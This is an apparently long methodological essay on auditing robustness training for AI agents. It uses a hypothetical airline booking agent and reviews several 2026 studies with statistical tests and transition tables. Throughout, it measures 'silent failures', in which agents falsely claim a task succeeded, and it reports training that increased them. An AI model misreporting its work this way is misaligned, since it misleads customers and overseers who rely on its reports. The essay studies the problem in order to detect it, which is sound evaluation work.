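Rerunning an agent on the same tasks will produce some recoveries and disruptions even without training in between. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), recorded successes tended to get worse when the agents repeated the tasks and recorded failures tended to get better, since those are the only directions in which their scores could change. These changes cancelled out, so no model's average score rose by more than 0.03. But on a set of 50 tasks, scores varied between repeats on 18% of tasks for the most consistent model and 46% for the least consistent.

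Retraining causes similar changes. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were right 78.3% of the time, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. If each classifier alone was right on half of those images, replacing one with the other would cause new errors on 5.2% of all images without improving accuracy.

The airline can measure this background by running the untrained agent again on the same tasks and fault schedules. Suppose 20 of the agent's 240 correct runs fail the second time, and 5 of its 120 visible failures become silent.

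| Change | After training | On a repeat without training | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct to any failure | 24 | 20 | 4 |
| Visible to silent failure | 32 | 5 | 27 |

Most of the 24 disruptions would probably have occurred without training, but most of the 32 moves from visible to silent failure would not. If we treat the counts as independent, the 95% interval for the number beyond the background is about −9 to 17 for disruptions and about 15 to 39 for moves to silent failure. Rerunning the unchanged agent should also turn about 20 failures into successes, since changes in either direction are equally likely. Subtracting this background leaves about 44 recoveries and 4 disruptions, so the net gain is still 40.

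This subtraction is approximate because the trained agent may be more or less erratic than the untrained one. It also doesn't show which 20 disruptions happened by chance. To find out, the team needs to run both agents several times on each task and schedule (see the section on repeated runs).

*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) shows how often comparing single runs gives the wrong result. The study collected ten answers to each of 2,000 exam questions from Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, then used them to class each question as reliably changed or not. Comparing a single answer from each version flagged 329 questions as changed, but 83 of these showed no reliable change over the ten answers. The comparison also missed 179 of the 425 questions that had reliably changed. Some of these mismatches may be due to temperature, which was 0 for the single answers and 0.7 for the sets of ten.

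Cacioli's cut-off for a reliable change is also lenient for questions of medium difficulty. It uses one margin of error for every question, and under the published margin for the Llama pair, a difference of two answers in ten counts as reliable. If both versions had a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, their scores would differ by at least that much about half the time.

Another way to look for real changes is to check whether they recur under slightly different conditions. *After the Fix* (2026) tests whether an agent benefits more from corrected records of earlier work than from uncorrected ones, using three record formats. In one setting, corrections in at least one format improved the result on 22 tasks and worsened it on 28. Only one task improved in all three formats, and only one got worse in all three.

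### When one error seems to become another

Even if chance is ruled out, the 32 pairs in the visible-to-silent cell don't prove that training turned one error into the other, because the two runs in a pair are separate attempts. The untrained agent may have given up after a time-out, while the trained agent got past the same time-out and later misquoted the fare. Training would then have fixed the first error and exposed a second one that the untrained agent stopped too early to make.

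The team can start by reading the 32 pairs and recording which fault or decision led to each failure. A stronger test is to give both agents the same history up to the time-out and let each continue several times. If the trained agent claims success more often than the untrained one, training has changed how the agent responds to the time-out itself.

The cause could also be extra training of any kind, with or without faults. *One to More, More to One* (2026) splits the average gain of its programming agents into contributions from tasks that improved and tasks that got worse. It notes that such before-and-after comparisons can't isolate the effect of a training stage without a control that skipped it. The airline should build the same transition table for the agent trained without faults. If that agent also has about 32 moves from visible to silent failure, practice with faults doesn't explain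 them.

### When recoveries outweigh disruptions

Training that helps on hard tasks can do harm on easy ones. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, give the condition for a net gain. Let $p$ be the failure rate before a change, $r$ the share of failures that become successes, and $d$ the share of successes that become failures. The success rate then changes by

$$\Delta=pr-(1-p)d$$

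This is positive when

$$p>\frac{d}{r+d}$$

For the airline, $p$ = 160/400 = 0.4, $r$ = 64/160 = 0.4 and $d$ = 24/240 = 0.1. The gain is 0.16 − 0.06 = 0.1, or 10 points, and the break-even failure rate is 0.1/0.5 = 20%. If requests in service were easier and the agent failed on only 10% of them before training, the same $r$ and $d$ would lower its success rate by 5 points. Both rates would probably differ on easier requests, so the team should measure them there.

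Vasudev and colleagues studied a critic, a small language model that predicts during a run whether an agent will fail. When the critic predicted failure, the software either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. The critic was good at ranking failed runs above successful ones (an AUROC of 0.94). But on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the interventions lowered one agent's success by about 26 points and did not raise any agent's average.

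In one batch of 100 questions, the agent based on Qwen-3-8B had 7 recoveries and 11 disruptions. It had failed on 42 questions without the critic, so $r$ was 17%, $d$ was 19%, and the break-even failure rate was 53%. Its actual failure rate of 42% was below that, so success fell by 4 points. In one disrupted run, the agent found the right answer, 1974, immediately, but after three interventions it searched further and answered 2004.

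The condition is an accounting identity, so it always gives the right sign when all three numbers come from the same runs. It becomes a prediction only when the team estimates $r$ and $d$ first and applies them to new runs. Vasudev and colleagues tried this on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks. In a pilot with 50 tasks, the agent failed 89% of the time, above a break-even rate of 82%, so they predicted a gain. On the full set of 202 tasks, success rose from 5.8% to 8.6% with the best of four versions of the intervention. The prediction was right, but the pilot's disruption rate of 56% is very rough because the pilot had only about five successes per pass through the tasks.

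The study reports no flip rate for agents that were just run again, but another of its results allows a rough estimate. With perfect selection between two attempts, the Qwen agent's success on HotPotQA would have been 68% instead of 57%. If both attempts were ordinary runs, the first failed and the second succeeded on about 11 of every 100 questions, and the reverse should have happened about as often. Chance alone could therefore produce about 11 disruptions per 100 questions. It can't explain the 26-point loss, which occurred with a different model, MiniMax-M2.1.

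MiniMax's errors also moved between classes. The share of questions it left unanswered rose from 3.3% to 46.1%, because repeated interventions used up its steps. The critic made the agent much less useful, cutting its success rate from 64% to an average of about 37% over the four versions of the intervention. But if the 46.1% also covers all four versions, the critic roughly halved the share of wrong answers, from about 33% to 17%.

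The full table matters partly because summary counts can be wrong. An appendix lists 61 recoveries and 62 disruptions for MiniMax across two benchmarks. Those counts would leave its success rate almost unchanged, but the measured rate fell by at least 25 points on each benchmark. Another appendix gives 7.3 disruptions per recovery. The condition doesn't depend on these counts, but readers can't use them to check how often each model recovered.

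### Testing whether the distribution changed

McNemar's test compares two success rates on matched pairs. It ignores pairs where both agents succeeded or both failed, and checks whether the rest split more unevenly than a fair coin would. With 64 recoveries and 24 disruptions,

$$\chi^2=\frac{(64-24)^2}{64+24}=18.2$$

A split this uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 tests if training had no effect on success. A smaller study can have a similar pattern and still be inconclusive. *Recursive Self-Improvement of Visuomotor Policies through Local Recovery Supervision* (2026) compared training a robot on recoveries with the same amount of ordinary training. Recovery training fixed 18 of 100 scenes and broke 8. Success was 10 percentage points higher, as in the airline example, but the p-value was 0.0755.

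McNemar's test can't reach the usual 5% threshold with five or fewer changed pairs, because even five changes in the same direction give an exact p-value of 0.0625. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (Prejzner, 2026) compared versions of language models with weights stored at different levels of precision. In one comparison, only one task had a different result, so the p-value of 1 was no evidence that the versions were equally good. In another, the p-value rose from 0.029 to 0.14 after Prejzner removed pairs of tasks that shared a prompt. The airline's four fault schedules for each task aren't independent either.

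The team can apply McNemar's test to one failure type at a time. Silent failure appeared in 47 pairs and disappeared in 15, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). Needless stops appeared in 15 pairs and disappeared in 7, which could be due to chance (p = 0.13). Matching narrows the 95% interval for the rise in silent failures to between 4.2 and 11.8 points, and for the change in needless stops to between −0.3 and +4.3 points. Silent failures still rose by more than the preset 2-point margin, and the result for needless stops is still undecided.

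The Stuart–Maxwell test asks whether any of the outcome totals changed. It extends McNemar's test to more than two classes:

$$\chi^2=\mathbf d^{\mathsf T}\mathbf V^{-1}\mathbf d$$

Here $\mathbf d$ lists the changes in the totals for any three of the four classes (the fourth follows from them). If $n_{ij}$ is the number of pairs that went from class $i$ to class $j$, and $n_{i+}$ and $n_{+i}$ are the totals for class $i$ before and after training, the entries of $\mathbf V$ are

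$$V_{ii}=n_{i+}+n_{+i}-2n_{ii},\qquad V_{ij}=-(n_{ij}+n_{ji})$$

For the airline, the result is 62, far above the 5% threshold of 7.8. But most of that comes from the drop in visible failures, and the result would be just as strong if all 80 of those runs had become correct. The test also misses changes that cancel out. If 20 correct runs became silent failures and 20 silent failures became correct, the totals would stay the same.

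Total variation distance measures the size of the change. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the outcome rates:

$$D=\frac12\left(|0.70-0.60|+|0.10-0.30|+|0.15-0.07|+|0.05-0.03|\right)=0.20$$

At least 20% of the pairs must therefore have changed class. The true figure is higher, at 138 of 400 (34.5%), because some moves cancelled out. The distance doesn't distinguish improvement from harm, so swapping the two agents would give the same number. It is also almost never exactly zero, since even two separate batches of 400 runs by the untrained agent would differ by about 0.04 on average.

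The team can use a permutation test to allow for runs on the same task being related. For each of the 100 tasks, a program flips a coin and, on heads, swaps the "before" and "after" labels on all four matched pairs. It then recalculates the distance. The program repeats the whole shuffle thousands of times, and the p-value is the share of shuffles that give a distance of 0.20 or more. Resampling whole tasks, as described earlier, gives an interval for each outcome's rate.

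A permutation test can test a different hypothesis from the one the researcher intended. In a second comparison, Cacioli found that 306 questions reliably improved between two versions of Qwen and 254 reliably got worse. In 95% of shuffles of the version labels, at most 299 questions got worse, so Cacioli concluded that the 254 were within the range of chance. But if a shuffle swaps all ten answers to a question together, a question that changed still counts as changed, and only the direction becomes random. Giving 560 changed questions random directions would put the 95% limit at about 299, matching the published figure. The test therefore seems to show only that deteriorations didn't outnumber improvements. Half of the changed questions moved by at least nine answers in ten, which is far too much for chance.

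### Weighting failures by what they cost

The tests treat every change of class alike, so they don't show which agent the airline should use. To choose between agents, the team can weight each type of failure by its severity. For example, a visible failure and a needless stop might each have a weight of 1, because a member of staff has to finish the booking, and a silent failure a weight of 5, because the customer may miss a flight.

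| | Untrained agent | Trained agent | Alternative agent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Visible failures × 1 | 120 | 40 | 84 |
| Silent failures × 5 | 140 | 300 | 120 |
| Needless stops × 1 | 12 | 20 | 12 |
| Total cost | 272 | 360 | 216 |

The trained agent succeeds more often than the untrained one but costs 32% more. The alternative agent succeeds as often as the trained one and costs the least of the three.

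The weight of 5 is a judgement, so the team should also report where the ranking reverses. If a silent failure costs $c$, the two original agents tie when

$$120+12+28c=40+20+60c$$

which gives the break-even cost of 2.25 from the first section. Sampling error blurs this point. If we treat the pairs as independent, the data clearly favour the trained agent when $c$ is below about 1.5 and the untrained agent when it is above about 4. Between those values, 400 pairs are too few to say which agent is cheaper.

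Silent failures deserve a high weight partly because they last longer. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) analyses 22 incidents over eight weeks in a working agent system. The incidents went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. People looking at the output discovered about 70% of them, and automated unit tests caught almost none. These incidents come from a single system, so an airline should estimate its own costs from complaints, refunds and staff time, and set the weights before it sees the results.

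### Comparing failures by step

A run that survives an early fault can still fail later. Training that only taught the agent to get past early time-outs could raise the number of late silent failures, because more runs would reach the point where those failures happen.

Suppose the airline's runs ended as follows. To keep the table small, it has only two periods.

| How the run ended | Untrained, steps 1–10 | Untrained, steps 11–20 | Trained, steps 1–10 | Trained, steps 11–20 |
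|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct | 100 | 140 | 100 | 180 |
| Visible failure | 90 | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| Silent failure | 8 | 20 | 10 | 50 |
| Needless stop | 10 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Runs active at the start | 400 | 192 | 400 | 270 |

Late silent failures rose from 20 with the untrained agent to 50 with the trained one, partly because more of the trained agent's runs were still active after step 10 (270, compared with 192). At the untrained agent's rate of 20 in 192, those 270 runs would have produced about 28 late silent failures, so longer survival accounts for about 8 of the 30 extra failures. The other 22 come from a higher failure rate among the surviving runs, 18.5% instead of 10.4%. The trained agent may check its late steps less carefully, or the additional surviving runs may be on harder tasks. Comparing late steps only on tasks where both agents' runs survived wouldn't settle which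 explanation is right, because training affects which runs survive.

The standard way to describe such data is cumulative incidence, the chance that a run has ended in a particular way by a given step. Medical statisticians use it for competing risks, which *Competing Risks* (2025) defines as events that prevent the event of interest from happening or being observed. A run that has already ended in a visible failure can't end in a silent one. *ATLAS* (2026), a study of survival prediction, gives the calculation for each step $t$:

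$$F_k(t)=F_k(t-1)+S(t-1)\frac{E_k(t)}{R(t)}$$

$$S(t)=S(t-1)\left(1-\frac{\sum_k E_k(t)}{R(t)}\right)$$

$F_k$ is the cumulative incidence of outcome $k$, and $S$ is the share of runs still active. $E_k(t)$ is the number of runs that end in outcome $k$ at step $t$, and $R(t)$ is the number active just before it. For the trained agent's silent failures, the first period gives 10/400 = 2.5%, and the second period adds 0.675 × 50/270 = 12.5%, for a total of 15%. Correct completion also ends a run, so it counts as an outcome. The incidences of all outcomes and the share still active add up to 100%.

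A common mistake is to use a separate Kaplan–Meier survival curve for each failure type. Each curve treats runs that ended in any other way as censored, meaning that observation stopped but the event could still have happened later. *Measuring Kaplan–Meier Overestimation Under Competing Risks* (2026) is about the resulting overestimate. For the trained agent, the curve would give a silent failure rate of 1 − (1 − 10/400)(1 − 50/270) = 20.6%, although only 15% of its runs failed silently. The team should treat runs as censored only if something unrelated to the agent, such as a power failure, cut them off.

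A single survival curve is enough when a run can fail in only one way. In Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, language models could wait for a large reward or take a smaller one at any of 20 steps, which counted as failure. Over 84,540 runs, the models gave different reasons for early and late failures. They cited impulse or craving in 42.6% of early failures and 16.0% of late ones, while fatigue rose to 19.7% of late failures. These reasons may not be the real causes, but they show that the mix of apparent causes can change just because runs last longer.

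The same question comes up whenever a task has stages. *How LLMs Fail and Generalize in RTL Coding for Hardware Design?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests models that write code for computer chips in a single response, without tools. The code has to compile and then pass a simulation. The paper concludes that training removes compilation errors but makes deeper functional failures worse. Its rates do show more functional failures after training, but code has to compile before it can fail the simulation, so the last column below counts only code that compiled.

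| Model and training | Did not compile | Compiled but failed | Failed, among code that compiled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, example solutions | 63.9% → 5.2% | 24.1% → 28.5% | 67% → 30% |
| DS-R1-Distill-32B, example solutions | 35.7% → 3.0% | 15.3% → 22.0% | 24% → 23% |
| K2-Think-SFT, reinforcement learning | 22.3% → 11.6% | 13.1% → 16.6% | 17% → 19% |
| K2-Think, reinforcement learning | 18.8% → 10.3% | 14.0% → 16.7% | 17% → 19% |

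For the first model, code that compiled was much more likely to work after training than before. It was about as likely to work for the second model and slightly less likely for the other two. The small declines could have arisen because the newly compiling code came from harder problems. These figures fit the researchers' description of errors moving to a later stage, but they don't support the claim that training generally made functional errors worse.

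Liu and colleagues also published transition tables, which show that the first model did more than reach the next stage after training. They classed each of 156 problems by its most common outcome in ten attempts. Of the 97 problems where the untrained model's most common outcome was a syntax error, 67 became passes after training and 27 became functional failures.

### When the order of the rules creates a shift

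The comparisons so far use outcomes. Teams often also compare causes, such as a badly formed tool call or a wrong fare. One run can contain several errors, and if the software assigns only one cause per run, the order of its rules determines which cause it records.

Prejzner's study shows how large this effect can be. The software labelled each failure by the first rule that matched: a wrong final answer, then a badly formatted response, then a problem with the tool calls. For the Polish model PLLuM, the software attributed 130 of 140 failures to arithmetic, but 90 of the 140 had both a wrong answer and a tool-call problem. Applying the rules in reverse order to the same runs would change the labels of 101 failures (72%).

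One mistake can also trigger two rules. Another of Prejzner's models sometimes wrote a tool's name in the wrong field. The software rejected the response as badly formatted, so the tool never ran, and the missing call counted as a tool-call problem too. Prejzner therefore based the main conclusions on measures that don't depend on rule order, such as how often each error occurred and how many steps failed runs took.

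If software labels each failed run with only the first error it finds, training can seem to turn one error into another. Suppose 50 failed airline runs each contain a badly formed call and a wrong fare, and the software checks for badly formed calls first. If training fixes the calls but not the fares, the label on all 50 runs changes from "badly formed call" to "wrong fare", even though the fares were already wrong before training.

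| | Before training | After training |
|---|---:|---:|
| One label per run: badly formed call | 50 | 0 |
| One label per run: wrong fare | 0 | 50 |
| All errors counted: badly formed call | 50 | 0 |
| All errors counted: wrong fare | 50 | 50 |

Counting every error shows that the fares in these 50 runs were already wrong before training. With only one label per run, the formatting errors seem to have become fare errors. The airline should record all the errors in each run. If it also needs a single main cause, it should repeat the comparison with the rules for choosing that cause in a different order. A shift that disappears when the order changes is no evidence that training moved any errors.

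## What published robustness-training studies show when audited this way

Published studies of robustness training usually report success rates but much less about the remaining failures. Four, however, give enough detail to show how the airline's checks can change the interpretation of a result.

The earliest study, *PALADIN* (Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues, 2025), fine-tuned four open models on more than 50,000 runs, about 80% of which contained a tool failure such as a time-out, a rejected login or malformed data. During a test run, the agent also looks up each error in a collection of over 55 known failures and follows the recovery recommended for the closest match. The rise in recovery from about 24% to 90%, given in the first section, is for one of these models, Gemma-3-12B.

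*Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B by reinforcement learning on customer-service and delivery tasks. In up to half of the practice runs, the simulated customer was vague or inconsistent, or a tool returned errors, incomplete data or false information. On retail tasks with such noise, Qwen3-8B's success rate rose from 24.1% to 36.4%.

*AgentRobustBench* trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with typos, duplicate tools and misleading tool descriptions. Across all the disturbed test tasks, it succeeded 46.3% of the time, compared with 40.4% for the same model trained on clean data.

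In *Learning What vs. Learning How*, Lee, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) changed the harness instead of injecting tool faults. They trained Qwen3-4B in some harnesses, tested it in others, and measured how the types of failure changed.

The table compares these studies with BENCH2ROBUST and *Luck Is Not Skill*, which earlier sections describe.

| Study | Kept out of training | Control trained without the faults | Agents trained per arm | Grader | Outcomes reported |
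|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vuddanti and colleagues | New errors, but the results mostly repeat the main ones | Yes; amount of training not reported | Not reported | GPT-5; blinding not reported | Success, recovery, false claims of success |
| Chen and colleagues | Not reported | Yes | Not reported | Claude Sonnet 4.5; blinding not reported | Success |
| *AgentRobustBench* | Six runtime errors | Yes, a public model | 1 | Program that checks the tool call | Success, two kinds of failure |
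| Lee and colleagues | One harness per benchmark | Yes, without practice in the test harness | 4 (1 for failure types) | Program; for failure types, also three people blind to the arm | Success, four kinds of failure |
| BENCH2ROBUST | Tasks | Not in the main comparison | 1 | The benchmark's success score | Success |
| *Luck Is Not Skill* | Two fault types | Yes, a small reference group | 3 | Program that checks the final records | Success |

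Test-time compute was easiest to compare in *AgentRobustBench*, where every agent gets one call and one more turn after a runtime error. Chen and colleagues gave their agents the same limits and published the tokens used on retail tasks. Lee and colleagues compared agents within the same harness, so the limits matched, but actual use may have differed. The efficiency scores published by Vuddanti and colleagues imply that the trained Gemma agent averaged 3.2 steps per task and the untrained one averaged 2.1.

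### How much of the gain came from practice with faults

Chen and colleagues provide a close control for this question by training the same models with the same algorithm and number of training steps, but without noise. The table averages success rates over six groups of tasks, counting each group equally.

| Model and training | Test without noise | Test with noise |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 19.3% | 14.9% |
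| Qwen3-8B, trained without noise | 28.6% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained with noise | 29.9% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 28.7% | 21.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained without noise | 35.9% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained with noise | 37.7% | 32.1% |

Training with noise raised the smaller model's score on the noisy test by 11.0 points, but training without noise raised it by 7.2. For the larger model, the gains were 10.7 and 6.0 points. Noise in training still seems to have helped, because the noise-trained agent scored higher in all six groups for both models. The amount of noise also mattered. When every practice run had noise, the smaller model succeeded on 13.25% of noisy delivery tasks, compared with 16% after training without noise.

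Chen and colleagues examined 23 retail tasks that the noise-trained agent solved and the untrained one didn't. In 78% of them, the untrained agent had gathered all the information it needed but never took the final action. In one case, a customer wanted to return a keyboard and a mouse, and the agent began recommending desk lamps. The paper doesn't count the tasks that only the untrained agent solved, so these results don't show whether training removed errors or only moved them.

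The noise-trained agent also wrote much longer messages. On noisy retail tasks, it used 4,248 output tokens per run, compared with 2,180 for the agent trained without noise, although it made fewer tool calls and reasoned at about the same length. A language model graded the runs, so the longer messages may have raised its grades. The easiest check would be to rerun τ²-bench's database comparison on the saved runs and compare the results with the agents' final messages, which would also reveal silent failures.

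The training tasks may also overlap with the test tasks. The appendix says the training tasks came from τ²-bench and VitaBench, which the tests were also based on, and it doesn't describe a split between the two sets. All the trained agents had this exposure, so it doesn't easily explain the noise-trained agent's lead, but their success rates could be lower on new tasks. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they worked mainly in synthetic environments and didn't cover every kind of noise. Their design supports the conclusion that training with noise raised graded success on these benchmarks more than the same training without it, though part of the difference could come from the training seed.

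### Training or a recovery manual

Vuddanti and colleagues combined training with a collection of recommended recoveries that the agent consults after an error. The table gives their results for Gemma. The last column is the share of failures in which the agent falsely claimed success.

| Agent | Task success | False claims of success |
|---|---:|---:|
| Untrained | 23.6% | 71.0% |
| Trained on successful runs only | 57.4% | 31.6% |
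| Critic model, with access to recommended recoveries 70% of the time | 72.8% | 26.7% |
| Fault-trained, without the manual | 57.3% | 34.9% |
| Fault-trained, with the manual | 78.4% | 17.5% |

Training on successful runs alone, the control, added 34 of the 55 points. Without the manual, the fault-trained agent completed no more tasks than the control, although it recovered from 61.4% of individual tool failures, compared with the control's 32.8%. Of the other three models, two completed more tasks with fault training without the manual than with the control, and one completed fewer. In three of the four models, fault training without the manual also led to a higher rate of false success claims than the control.

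These comparisons are rough, because the figures without the manual may come from a different set of test tasks. The paper also reports the full Gemma agent's task success as 87.4% in the text but 78.4% in the main table. But Vuddanti and colleagues themselves conclude that recovery depends on the manual.

Training and the manual together seem to have reduced silent failures. The size of the reduction is unclear because the formula divides false claims by "total failures", which could mean failed tasks or failed tool calls. If it means failed tasks, false claims fell from about 54% of all tasks to 4%.

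GPT-5 wrote the example recoveries, simulated the tools and graded the results, so the agent may have scored well partly because it recovered in the way GPT-5 prefers. The test on new errors doesn't settle this, since its figures match the main results for every model, apart from Gemma's task success. The evidence supports the claim that the whole package helps in this simulator, but not that training alone does. To find out what training adds, the researchers could give the manual to the untrained agent and to the one trained on successful runs, and have both consult it after every error. This would need no further training.

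### Fewer abandoned tasks, and perhaps more wrong calls

*AgentRobustBench* tests agents on 199 tasks under each of six runtime errors, such as a time-out or a rate limit, for 1,194 runs per agent. These are the untrained faults mentioned earlier. Training closed 27% of the gap on them, though that figure depends on which agent is the baseline.

| Qwen2.5-3B agent | No disturbance | Runtime errors |
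|---|---:|---:|
| Untrained | 60.8% | 37.1% |
| Imitated clean examples | 59.8% | 2.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, clean data | 63.8% | 32.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, disturbed data | 64.3% | 41.2% |

The agent trained on disturbed data did 8.9 points better under runtime errors than the one trained on clean data, but only 4.1 points better than the untrained model. Even if all 1,194 runs were independent, a 4.1-point difference would be barely distinguishable from chance. Training on clean data seems to have made the model worse at handling runtime errors, and disturbed data prevented this. The decline was far larger when the model learned by imitating clean examples. A study therefore needs both an untrained agent and an equally trained control.

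The researchers also classified the failures of the two agents trained by reinforcement learning. They report that wrong tool calls rose from 53.0% to 65.8% of failures. The number of failures fell from 808 to 702, though, so the counts are more informative:

| Outcome under runtime errors | Clean data | Disturbed data |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct | 386 | 492 |
| No further call | 380 | 240 |
| Wrong call | 428 | 462 |
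| Total | 1,194 | 1,194 |

The agent trained on disturbed data gave up much less often. Wrong calls rose only from 35.8% to 38.7% of all runs, and the 95% interval for the change is −1.0 to +6.7 points if we treat the runs as independent. This is weak evidence that errors moved from giving up to making wrong calls. Even if the whole increase is real, the agent trained on disturbed data is the better choice unless a wrong call does more than about four times as much harm as an abandoned task.

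The agent may have been right to abandon some of the tasks. In one of the six errors, the tool rejects the user's credentials as invalid or expired. *AgentRobustBench* gives full credit for making the correct call again and none for giving up. In their error catalogue, Vuddanti and colleagues recommend instead that the agent stop and report the failure when credentials are missing or invalid. The easiest improvement would be to use the existing outputs to score this error separately and to classify the untrained model's failures too.

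Another experiment gives better evidence that some of the benefit carries over to disturbances absent from training. The researchers trained an agent on noisy text and confusing duplicate tools, then tested it on misleading information about a tool's cost or speed. Its success rate rose from 18.8% to 23.0%. The rate reached 30.3% when a training set of the same size also included misleading information of that kind. Just over a third of the 11.5-point gain therefore didn't require training on that type of disturbance.

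The researchers say their method reduces the gap without eliminating it. They trained only a 3-billion-parameter model and tested it on single requests, so the results don't show what happens over a long task. The design supports the narrower claim that training on disturbed data rather than clean data made this model less likely to give up after an unfamiliar error.

### Better in one harness and worse in another

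Lee and colleagues found a much clearer shift. They trained Qwen3-4B on puzzles in a single harness, Terminus-2, using either imitation of a larger model's successful runs or reinforcement learning. They then tested the trained models in that harness and three others.

| Training in Terminus-2 | Terminus-2 | mini-swe | Goose | Aider |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 18.8% | 58.7% | 24.6% | 20.8% |
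| Imitation | 52.9% | 57.1% | 26.8% | 2.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 41.1% | 59.9% | 28.7% | 22.0% |

Imitation learning raised the success rate by 34 points in Terminus-2 but reduced it to nearly zero in Aider. A team that tested only the first three harnesses would have missed the drop in Aider. Reinforcement learning produced a smaller gain in Terminus-2 but no loss in the other harnesses. The imitation figures average four training runs and the reinforcement learning figures average two, so a single unlucky seed probably doesn't explain the difference.

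Of these studies, the reinforcement learning result comes closest to showing improvement without a shift. It covers only success rates, so the types of failure could still have changed within each harness. Lee and colleagues also didn't try reinforcement learning on the benchmark where imitation did the most harm, a test of multi-step function calls. On that benchmark, imitating runs in one harness raised success in that harness from 44.6% to 53.8%, but lowered success in another from 33.5% to 0.1%.

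### Removal and movement in the same result

The failure analysis by Lee and colleagues shows that training can remove many errors while another kind becomes more common. It compares two trained agents rather than one agent before and after training. The first learned from successful runs in harnesses other than the test harness. The second also had "harness rehearsal", practice runs in the test harness with instructions that spell out every operation. Rehearsal teaches the agent to use the harness without requiring it to work out the task.

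On MedAgentBench, the benchmark with simulated medical records, rehearsal raised the average success rate over four training runs from 6.2% to 40.5%. The gain remained when the researchers cut the second agent's training set to the size of the first's, so the extra practice data doesn't explain it.

For the failure analysis, they used one agent from each arm and ran it four times on each of 61 tasks, or 244 runs. Failures fell from 223 to 158. A program labelled every failure, and three people labelled a sample. Applying the published percentages to all the failures gives these estimates, which don't always add up because of rounding:

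| Type of failure | Program, without rehearsal | Program, with rehearsal | People, without rehearsal | People, with rehearsal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Invalid call | 7 | 60 | 9 | 65 |
| Answer submitted incorrectly | 169 | 2 | 183 | 65 |
| Run didn't end properly | 4 | 2 | 0 | 13 |
| Wrong approach or content | 43 | 96 | 31 | 13 |
| All failures | 223 | 158 | 223 | 158 |

Both sets of labels show fewer total failures but far more invalid calls, which the harness couldn't read or carry out. By the program's count, invalid calls rose from about 3% to 25% of all runs, so they became more common overall, not just as a share of failures.

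For the rest, the program's labels show failures with the wrong approach or content more than doubling, while the annotators' labels show them falling by more than half. The labels differ mainly because some agents wrote an answer and then repeated invalid calls until they ran out of time. The program counted these runs as wrong answers, but the annotators attributed the failures to the agent's use of the harness. Each run also got only one label, for its first decisive error, so part of the shift could come from the labelling, as in the wrong-fare example in the previous section.

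The human estimates are also imprecise. The annotators labelled 100 failures from three benchmarks, which leaves only about 17 per agent on MedAgentBench, so the true number of invalid calls, estimated at 65, could be anywhere from about 34 to 101.

The annotators didn't know which agent had produced a run, but they could see the program's label. They didn't simply copy it, since after rehearsal they attributed 92% of the MedAgentBench failures to the agent's use of the harness, while the program attributed 39% to it. But the label could still have influenced doubtful cases and made the annotators agree with one another more often. All three agreed on whether the harness or the task was the problem in 80% of the sample, with a kappa of 0.61. The easiest improvement would be for new annotators to label the same 100 failures without seeing the program's labels. To measure the shift more precisely,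 they could then label all 381 MedAgentBench failures and record every error in each run.

On the function-calling benchmark, much of the apparent movement of errors came from more runs getting past the harness. By the program's labels, failures to use the harness correctly fell from 65.8% to 7.0% of runs, while failures with the wrong approach or content rose from 10.4% to 35.1%. But the share of runs that got past the harness also rose, from 34.2% to 93.0%. If those runs had failed on approach or content at the earlier rate, such failures would have made up about 28% of all runs. The increase in runs getting past the harness therefore accounts for about 18 of the 25 extra points. The rest could be because the agent got worse at the tasks or because the additional runs were on harder ones.

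The four training runs give good evidence that practising in the test harness improves success. The evidence about failure types is weaker, since it comes from one agent per arm. Lee and colleagues point out that they relied mainly on one small model, kept only one harness per benchmark out of training, and left out tasks that depend on special tools or memory. They don't publish a transition table like the one for chip code in the previous section, so we can't tell how many of the new invalid calls occurred on tasks the first agent had solved.
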